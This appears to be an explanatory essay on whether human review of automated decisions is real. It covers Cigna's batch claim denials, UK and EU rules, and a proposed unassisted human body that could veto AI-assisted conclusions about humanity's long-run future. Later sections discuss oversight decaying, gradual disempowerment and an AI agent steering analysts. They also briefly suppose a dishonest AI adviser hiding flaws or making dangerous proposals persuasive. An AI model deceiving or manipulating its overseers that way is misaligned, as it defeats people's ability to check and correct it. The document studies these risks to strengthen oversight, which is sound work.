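Britain's new articles generally allow solely automated decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. These rules protect people less than the EU's ban does, but they also give organisations less reason to fake a review. A bank in the EU that admits its software decides alone may have to stop, whereas a British bank must offer these safeguards. The British bank can still save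 money by pretending that a clerk decides.

The British approach relies on people to ask for a review after the decision. That lets an organisation spend its reviewers' time on disputed cases, where the person affected may supply facts the software lacked. People who don't know they can object, or don't have the energy to, get no human review.

### Europe's rule for high-risk AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, education and the courts, even if a person makes the final decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the article as requiring the maker to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent,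 trained people with enough authority.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them as part of changes to simplify the Act, which received final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, Bauer reports.

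The Commission's draft guidelines also try to prevent companies from avoiding high-risk status by adding a human reviewer. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, says a system stays high-risk if the reviewer cannot actually overturn its output, but argues that this ability is hard for outsiders to verify. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person would catch an error. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to do the job or how to enforce the rule.

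| Law | When it applies | What the reviewer needs | What follows if review is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | Authority and competence to change the result | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, with "alone" defined as no meaningful human involvement | Authority and competence, according to the regulator | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards |
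| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | The AI system is high-risk, whoever decides | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | The maker or user may breach the Act, from December 2027 |

### Cigna's 300,000 denials in 100 hours

The best-known case of sign-off without review comes from American health insurance. Many US states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without reading them.

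Cigna's PxDx software checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software put the claim in a queue for denial, and a company doctor signed off on a whole batch at once. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

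Cigna replied that the software sped up payments and checked claims only after treatment, so nobody went without care. But patients could still receive a bill. Many of the claims were for a few hundred dollars, and in one internal document the company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If that was right, a wrong denial usually stood, because few patients challenged a decision the doctor had made without reading the file.

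Each denial carried a doctor's authority, though the doctor had used no medical judgement. One defence of the process is that comparing two codes takes no medical skill, so a doctor had little to add. If so, the company could have asked lawmakers for permission to automate the denials openly.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in California in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. One of them, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, said that her doctor had ordered an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer and that Cigna had refused to pay for it. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let others continue. Some of the insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge did not accept that letting an algorithm decide was consistent with that promise. He was deciding only whether the patients had a case to argue and did not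 rule on whether they had proved it.

State legislatures also responded to worries about automated denials, and their wording differs in ways that matter.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues may make that decision. Texas went further in 2025 by banning insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". This avoids the loophole in "solely", but leaves room to argue about how much a doctor may rely on software before the software has partly made the decision. Under Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, a medical director must review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

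Arizona's law requires the independent judgement that patients want, but an inspector can't observe it. Review times can show only that it was missing, as they did at Cigna.

### Whether oversight rules ask for the impossible

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Green also argues that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency can buy a questionable algorithm, promise that staff will correct its mistakes, and then blame the staff when they don't.

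Considerable evidence supports the first objection. The bail judges' overrides mostly made decisions worse, and the doctors followed a failing AI. But some reviewers succeed, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when their software malfunctioned. They had information the software lacked, which suggests that a legislature should ask what reviewers know before it requires a review. The second objection is harder to test because nobody can easily count the systems an agency would have rejected without being able to promise human oversight.

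Explaining why software reached a conclusion may not make reviewers better at spotting a bad one, though lawmakers often hope it will. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for this doubt from an experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that supports projects on social problems. In the experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries in a health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation.

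On criteria that called for personal judgement, evaluators who saw explanations followed the AI 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only its recommendations. On objective criteria, explanations made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way. This shows that explanations persuade people, but not that they mislead them, because subjective criteria have no agreed right answer and the evaluators might have been following good advice.

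A 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants comes closer to showing harm. The clinicians chose worse treatments when they saw wrong recommendations with simple explanations, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions. But the guide also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had a reason to get the answer right.

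These results may be consistent if an explanation's effect depends on how easily the reviewer can check it. "The applicant's income is too low, see page 3 of the file" directs a loan officer to a page that may prove the software wrong. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's overall financial profile gives her nothing to look up, and may make the recommendation more convincing. A law that requires explanations but not evidence the reviewer can check might therefore increase rubber-stamping.

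### What the European guide proposes

The EDPS accepts much of Green's case. Its guide states that human oversight cannot make up for a defective system and should be only one safeguard among several. The EDPS differs from Green mainly because it thinks organisations can make oversight work if they design it carefully. The reviewer needs the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the software, and intentions that fit the job.

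The last of these is easy to overlook. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt programme matched tax records with welfare claims and sent people demands for repayment, many of them wrong. According to the EDPS, the employees who were supposed to review the notices had the power and understanding to reject them, but managers set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The guide also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre on 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Training in how the software works would not solve either problem.

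The EDPS suggests several measures. Two people can judge a case without seeing each other's answers. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the software's, although in the heart-sound experiment this did little to stop doctors from following a broken AI. Outside auditors can check how often staff depart from recommendations. Organisations can also copy airport security, where software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images and tells the screener at once whether she caught them.

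The EDPS's most consequential idea is that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding alone. The guide disclaims any legal interpretation, so this is unenforceable design advice. If it became a legal rule, it would extend the logic of the Amsterdam ruling by requiring an organisation that wanted credit for human review to prove the review was real.

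Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it must justify using it and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. These reviewers would know less than the agency, so the original problem would recur. But their task would be easier than that of a clerk with thousands of files, because they could spend weeks on one system and refuse to approve it until the agency produced test results.

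### Time, training and competence

A legislature can easily require time, training and records, because inspectors can check all of them.

Minimum review times would rule out the worst cases. If each of Cigna's 300,000 denials had taken five minutes, the work would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 80 doctors working full-time for two months. But if a doctor costs $150 an hour, five minutes costs $12.50, which is still little compared with a claim worth several hundred dollars. A minimum time would make careless denials slower and slightly less profitable, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone read the file.

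Training has had mixed results, since the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI were still less accurate when the AI's advice was wrong. Records of the review are more useful because they can show that a reviewer opened nothing. Written reasons used to be some further evidence that the reviewer had thought about the case, but a language model can now write a plausible, case-specific reason for each of a thousand refusals in minutes.

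Competence is harder to require, though the law could define it by reviewers' results on an independent test with planted errors. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 71% and 87%, which is precise enough for a pass mark. The test would also need cases without errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Testing would have to continue after reviewers first passed, with new kinds of error.

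Such a test works only where experts agree on the right answer. They can usually agree on whether an insurer misread a diagnosis, but not on whether a young offender deserves mercy. Where they can't agree, the law can require the reviewer to hear the person affected, as Uber did with one of the four drivers, and forbid employers from punishing reviewers who disagree with the software.

A law that tests reviewers must also provide for the case where none of them pass. If the software is better than any available reviewer and its remaining errors are too subtle for people to find, no amount of time or training will make the review real. The legislature can then ban the system and accept worse decisions, or openly let it decide and rely on audits, appeals and compensation.

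## A human veto over AI-assisted conclusions about the long-run future

Experts can usually agree on whether an insurer misread a diagnosis, but nobody has a comparable way to check a conclusion about what humanity should do with the next million years. Some philosophers want people to think about that question for a very long time before doing anything irreversible. AI advisers will probably do much of the thinking, so people could end up approving conclusions they had little part in reaching. One possible safeguard is an *unassisted body*, a group of people who deliberate without AI and can veto those conclusions.

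### The long reflection and its advisers

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call this period of thought the *long reflection*. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the passage in Ord's book *The Precipice* that introduces the idea. Humanity first secures itself against extinction and similar catastrophes, then takes time "to reflect upon what we truly desire" and which future would be best. The standard example of a decision that should wait is whether to settle other star systems, because a civilisation that spread its values across the galaxy might never be able to change them. Early accounts mentioned a period of ten thousand years or more, but Ord and MacAskill seem to have meant only that waiting that long could be worthwhile if the questions were hard enough.

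Critics reply that a world would hardly resemble ours if it put off every irreversible change for centuries, and that people might come to see permanent discussion as ideal. A small group could prolong the period forever if ending it required a strong consensus, and so could a body with an absolute veto that worked without AI assistance.

The reflection might also be hurried. If AI develops quickly, people may face some of the most important decisions within a few years, with AI advisers forecasting the results of each option and raising objections no philosopher has thought of. Suppose such an adviser concludes that humanity should fill distant planets with digital minds of a particular kind, and a government that has relied on it for a decade agrees. The unassisted body would then decide whether to let the government launch the probes.

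### Proposals for a human check

Little seems to have been published on this exact arrangement. The nearest proposal is in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Under this proposal, the first AI systems that people defer to would remain *corrigible*, or open to correction, by a group of people or an institution that people ultimately run. Those systems would then work on improving their own alignment and wisdom, so they would not have to be perfect at the start. An unassisted body would have a narrower power, since it would rule on conclusions and not on the AI systems themselves, but its members would also have to reach their verdicts without AI.

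The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues nearly the opposite, that once AI systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, people should give them most high-stakes decisions, and the systems should sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. On this view, locking in today's values would be much worse than allowing such changes. A veto could lock them in if the body holding it refused every conclusion it found strange. Most people three centuries ago would have refused several moral conclusions that now seem obvious.

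Neither proposal comes with evidence about how an unassisted body would behave, because no such body exists. The evidence has to come from other kinds of review.

### How the veto could decay

Decades of research in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control support the earlier point that people pay less attention to a machine as it becomes more reliable. Experts seem as prone to this as novices, and training does little to prevent it. Adding more people may not help, because each tends to leave the checking to the others. The danger fades once a machine makes almost no mistakes, but it might never be possible to show that a moral adviser had reached that point, since nobody could count its mistakes.

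Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, considers reviewers who, unlike complacent ones, could not check the adviser even if they tried. *Algocracy* is his term for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit what people can contribute. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand their basis, and that complicated algorithms make both harder. He thinks that using human review to fix this leads to a dilemma. If the algorithm's reasoning is beyond human understanding, nobody can review it. If a few specialists can follow it, everyone else has to rely on them, and power passes to the specialists.

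An unassisted body would face this dilemma if a proposal depended on new physics and a forecast covering a million years. Its members would need someone to explain the argument, and the explainers would choose what to emphasise, probably with help from AI. Giving each member a personal AI would defeat the purpose of the body, and Danaher doubts that it would work anyway. Most people would depend on whoever built their assistant. He also points to chess, where the people who understood the game best did not form the best human–computer teams, and strong players were too inclined to second-guess the machine.

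*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. If that is right, the body may not need to follow the whole argument. It could demand proof on particular points, such as whether later generations could reverse the decision. Two of the ethics boards in the surgical gel test did something similar when they asked for documents instead of trying to find the danger themselves.

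A body could understand everything and still lose its power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, because people would slowly lose influence over the systems that run society. Ordinary incentives could cause this without any AI being hostile. Governments, for instance, have had to pay attention to people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, governments will have less reason to pay attention to people.

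A veto depends on the same kind of support, because someone has to fund the body that holds it, send it proposals and obey its refusals. A government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation could abolish the body after its first serious refusal, much as Luxembourg's parliament removed the Grand Duke's veto. The government could also keep the body for as long as the body approved everything.

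*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a deliberate halt could interrupt that progress during a long reflection, which might last centuries. But a veto could lose its support within a decade or two, so the assumption would not have to hold for long.

### Whether moral questions are different

We can check a medical AI against patients' later test results and a chess engine against the games it wins or loses, but a moral adviser has no such record. We therefore have no accuracy rate to use in the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer should usually defer to a proposer that is right 99% of the time.

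Some evidence suggests that AI judges less well where no answer key exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. The test also measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than theirs could score badly.

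The larger difficulty is that people may defer to an adviser that nobody has shown to be better than they are. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), an Anthropic study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to use data to decide whether an organisation should extend or end a policy. Each analyst worked with an AI coding agent and made four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ, followed by the recommendation. For each of these five choices, the researchers tossed a coin to pick which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know that its preference was random.

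On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other one. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

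The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which chance could explain. Yet its randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The agent seems to have influenced the result mainly through the earlier steps. A body that reviewed only an adviser's final conclusion could therefore miss the choices that determined it, such as which futures to compare or whose interests to count.

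Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. The analysts also worked with the agent throughout, while an unassisted body would see the adviser's work only at the end. But Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) rightly contrasts the result with the usual assumption that experts keep the decisions that matter, since these experts did not keep them even though the agent had no track record.

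A better argument for the veto is that people have authority over their own values. A doctor who disagrees with an accurate AI about a heart murmur is probably wrong, but someone who refuses a future because she doesn't want to live in it isn't making that kind of mistake. Being cleverer doesn't give an adviser the right to overrule her. The argument supports a public vote better than a decision by a dozen members, who cannot know what everyone else wants. Iceland's president kept his veto largely because a refusal passed the question to voters. The argument also leaves out people who haven't been born, who have a stake in the decision but cannot vote.

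An AI adviser may also change what people want. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that people making moral choices conformed to an AI's recommendations about as often as to a human majority when the AI gave reasons. Without reasons, its answers had little effect. The paper conjectures that such reasons may change people's attitudes for longer than pressure from a majority does. Noticing the influence doesn't seem to protect people much. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants who noticed that AI arguments tailored to them were having an influence still changed their rankings and did not think worse of the AI.

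Extreme cases appear to be rare. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found the potential for severe disempowerment in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Severe disempowerment means that AI has shaped someone's beliefs, values or actions so much that it fundamentally compromises their own judgement. For the long reflection, however, a slight push in one direction on nearly everyone could matter more than severe harm to a few. Members who gave up AI when they joined the body would still bring values that AI had helped to form. It would also be hard to say which of those changes were illegitimate, since the purpose of the reflection is to learn from good arguments.

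### What independent errors are worth

The remaining argument for the veto is that people who work without AI will make different mistakes from the adviser's. An honest adviser that notices a disastrous flaw will presumably fix it before submitting the proposal, so the disastrous flaws that reach the body are those the adviser missed or, if it was dishonest, hid. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the adviser is of little use against such flaws, and people may share more of those blind spots than one would hope. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people tended to miss the same commands as the automated check.

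Independence among the members matters too. Suppose the body has 12 members, each with a 5% chance of noticing a particular disaster. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If they all share the same blind spots, it stays at 5%. But if each independent member also wrongly objects to 1% of good proposals, at least one of the 12 will object to about 11% of them, so a single objection should trigger a closer look rather than automatic refusal. Members also need to judge separately before they talk, or they may leave the work to one another.

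Shared advice weakens this independence. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices converge, even though AI systems tend to be sycophantic. Telling users what they already believe should push people with different opinions further apart, but the useful information in the conversations seems to have outweighed this effect. Convergence is good when the advice is right, but it leaves fewer people to object when the advice is wrong.

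Independent errors have no value without some skill, since a body that refused proposals at random would add nothing.

### When the veto pays for itself

An example with invented numbers shows how much skill the body needs. Suppose it considers 1,000 proposals, of which 999 are good and one would be a disaster that would destroy 10,000 units of whatever people value. The body wrongly blocks 5% of the good proposals, and each wrong refusal loses 10 units, or about 500 in total. If it has a 30% chance of catching the disaster, the veto prevents an average loss of 3,000 units and is clearly worth having. At a 3% chance, it prevents an average loss of only 300 and does more harm than good.

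| Chance of catching the disaster | Good proposals blocked | Average loss prevented | Cost of wrong refusals | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 5% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 3% | 5% | 300 | 500 | −200 |
| 3% | 1% | 300 | 100 | 200 |

In general, let *p* be the share of proposals that are disastrous, *L* the cost of a disaster, *c* the cost of blocking a good proposal and *f* the share of good proposals that the body blocks. The veto pays if the chance of catching a disaster is greater than

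*f* × (1 − *p*)*c* / (*pL*)

With the numbers above, this comes to just under 5%, almost the same as *f*. A body that refused one proposal in twenty at random would break even, so this body only has to do better than chance.

The body could do worse than chance if disastrous proposals looked better than good ones. An adviser with bad aims, or a person using it, might make a dangerous proposal unusually persuasive, while honest proposals kept their visible flaws. Complacent members, by contrast, would probably refuse less of everything. The last row of the table shows a body that catches only 3% of disasters but blocks only 1% of good proposals, and it still does slightly more good than harm. Rubber-stamping would make the veto nearly worthless but not harmful, unless other people became careless because they thought the body was checking.

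The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the losses. If only one proposal in 10,000 were disastrous, the body would have to catch half of the disasters. If a disaster meant a loss of a million units, catching one in 2,000 would be enough. People can easily imagine losses of that size for decisions about the whole future, but wrongly blocking a very good future might be almost as bad. Nobody can estimate these figures well enough to settle the argument.

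The body's designers can, however, make wrong refusals less harmful. If a refusal only sent a proposal back for another look, and a wrong one did 1 unit of harm instead of 10, the break-even point would fall to 0.5%. A refusal could also expire after ten years unless the body renewed it with new reasons, or it could go to a public vote. Either rule would make it harder for a small group to prolong the reflection forever.

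### Keeping the body's judgement sharp

A body that considered ten proposals a year would face one disaster a century in this example, so it could never learn from experience whether it was catching enough of them. It could find out from seeded tests within a few years. If organisers planted 20 disastrous proposals, a body with a 30% chance of catching each would catch at least four about 89% of the time. A body at the 5% break-even point would catch that many less than 2% of the time. The organisers would have to include good proposals too, and someone outside the body would have to stop any planted disaster that it approved. Planting also makes the proposals less reliable, and people pay attention when what they review is unreliable.

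It is hard to know what counts as a disaster when people disagree about values. Test writers could use faults that nobody would defend, such as a forecast that contradicts its own data or an inconspicuous clause that makes a reversible decision permanent. They could also use unfamiliar wording to disguise a principle that the members had already rejected. Old arguments for slavery would make a poor test, because everyone now knows they are wrong. Seeded tests can therefore show whether the body finds hidden flaws, but not whether it would recognise a moral mistake that its whole society shares.

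Members also need practice at deciding. Asking them to judge before they see the AI's answer may not be enough. Doctors who judged first in the heart-sound experiment still changed correct answers, and many of Anthropic's analysts switched sides. Letting the body settle some questions entirely by itself would be a stronger safeguard. Those decisions should be reversible, because practicing on real decisions leads to some extra mistakes.

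New Zealand's accident insurer designed its software to accept straightforward claims, refuse none, and pass the rest to staff. An adviser could similarly settle minor, reversible questions alone and leave irreversible ones to people, who would then have fewer cases and more time for each. The body should also rule early on which aims and options the adviser may consider, since programmers reject an AI agent's plans far more often than its individual commands, and Anthropic's analysts were influenced most before they reached the final recommendation.

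Published reasons are harder to rely on. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews research on doctors and concludes that explanations change how much weight they give an AI's advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In some of that research, explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. This is a reason for concern if the reviewing body is made up of ordinary citizens, but recruiting experts may not solve the problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people that compared a system that recommended an answer with one built around hypotheses for users to assess. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them accept weaker evidence and changed the kinds of error they made, and experts were as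 susceptible as novices.

The adviser could therefore give the body the evidence for and against several futures without recommending one. The members would still have to publish their own reasons for every approval and refusal. Experiments suggest, though not conclusively, that people who must answer for their accuracy defer less to machines. But Anthropic's analysts could also give reasons for their choices, and most of those reasons came from the agent. An independent office should compare the members' reasons with the adviser's text and ask for a fresh panel when most of them match. A match would not prove rubber-stamping, since members may repeat a good argument because it convinced them. The fresh panel could hear the evidence without the adviser's wording, which would show whether other people reach the same verdict.
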